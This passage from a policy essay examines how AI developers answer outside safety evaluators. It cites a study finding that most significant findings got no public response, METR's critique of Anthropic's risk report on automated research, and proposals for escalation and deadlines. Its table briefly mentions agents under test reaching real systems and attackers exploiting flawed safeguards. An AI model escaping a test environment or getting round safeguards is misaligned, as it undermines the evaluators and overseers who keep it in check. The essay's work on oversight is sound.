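The researchers judged 179 findings to be significant risks, and looked for a specific and proportionate public response from the company to each one. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%). They also found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy, but only one had led to binding action.

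These figures measure public evidence of a response, so the true rate of repair could be much higher. A company may fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting whoever reported the fault. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings without such evidence, they would have acted on 57% of the 179 rather than 14%. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

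The study also covers only published reports. Private exchanges, such as UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025, probably lead to more repairs than public reports, because the two teams work together and the developer can test each fix. But a company that invites testers in is also more likely to want to hear about its faults. Deciding which findings are significant and which responses are proportionate takes judgement, and another team might decide differently. Casper has long argued for stronger outside access, so a replication by researchers with other views would be useful.

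METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows a kind of response that the study's definition leaves out. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The survey behind that conclusion was small and not detailed enough, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence suggested that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't automate research in key fields. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

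METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the report's revision, and recommended that readers use the original. The original lets readers see what the report was like before anyone criticised it. If METR had published only the updated review, readers would not have seen the faults or the evidence that outside review had found them. But correcting a report makes the evidence more accurate without making any model safer, so it is reasonable for the Belfer researchers to count only practical measures.

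### Who has to answer, and by when

A company can easily ignore a finding that isn't addressed to a specific person. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to name a senior employee responsible for safety, who would be formally required to review the findings and oversee the response. The developer would also publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it will adopt and how, and periodic updates on its progress. If every company did this, researchers could count how many problems had been fixed instead of guessing.

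A senior employee can act quickly, but may have made the decision that the evaluator is criticising. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. These bodies can overrule managers, but they may hear only what managers choose to tell them. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for evaluators to have direct contact with boards, which would keep managers from softening a finding before it reaches the board.

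The most serious unresolved concerns would eventually go to a government body. CAISI or UK AISI could check the finding and warn other parts of government, but CAISI can't order a company to fix a problem and UK AISI is not a regulator, so the company could still refuse to act. A regulator or attorney general has more power, but may lack the technical staff to judge whether the evaluator is right. The evaluator's contract also needs an exception to its confidentiality clause, or warning the government might count as a breach.

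Incident-reporting laws cover part of this gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law doesn't require them to report an evaluator's warning that such an incident is likely.

Other industries set deadlines for answers to inspectors. When the US National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the transport secretary, the secretary has 90 days to say in writing whether the department will adopt it, and must give reasons for any refusal. After an inspection of a drug factory, the company generally has 15 business days to respond if it wants the Food and Drug Administration to consider its answer before deciding on a warning letter. Ninety days would be far too long for many AI findings, since a developer may release a new model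 in that time. A contract could set shorter deadlines for more urgent findings, as in this illustration:

| Finding | First response due | If the response is inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Agents under test can reach real systems | Within an hour, by stopping the test | The evaluator tells the board and the authorities at once |
| Attackers could use a fault in a safeguard | Within two working days, with a date for the repair | The evaluator tells the board, then the government if the danger is grave |
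| The evidence doesn't support a safety claim | Within 30 days, and before the company relies on the claim for a release | The evaluator tells the board and publishes the disagreement |

A developer must also be free to disagree with an evaluator, because evaluators make mistakes and a proposed repair may do more harm than good. A developer that disagrees should publish its reasons, as OpenAI did for the recommendations it declined when it tested gpt-oss. If the developer accepts the finding, the evaluator should repeat the original test after the repair and say publicly whether the fault is gone.
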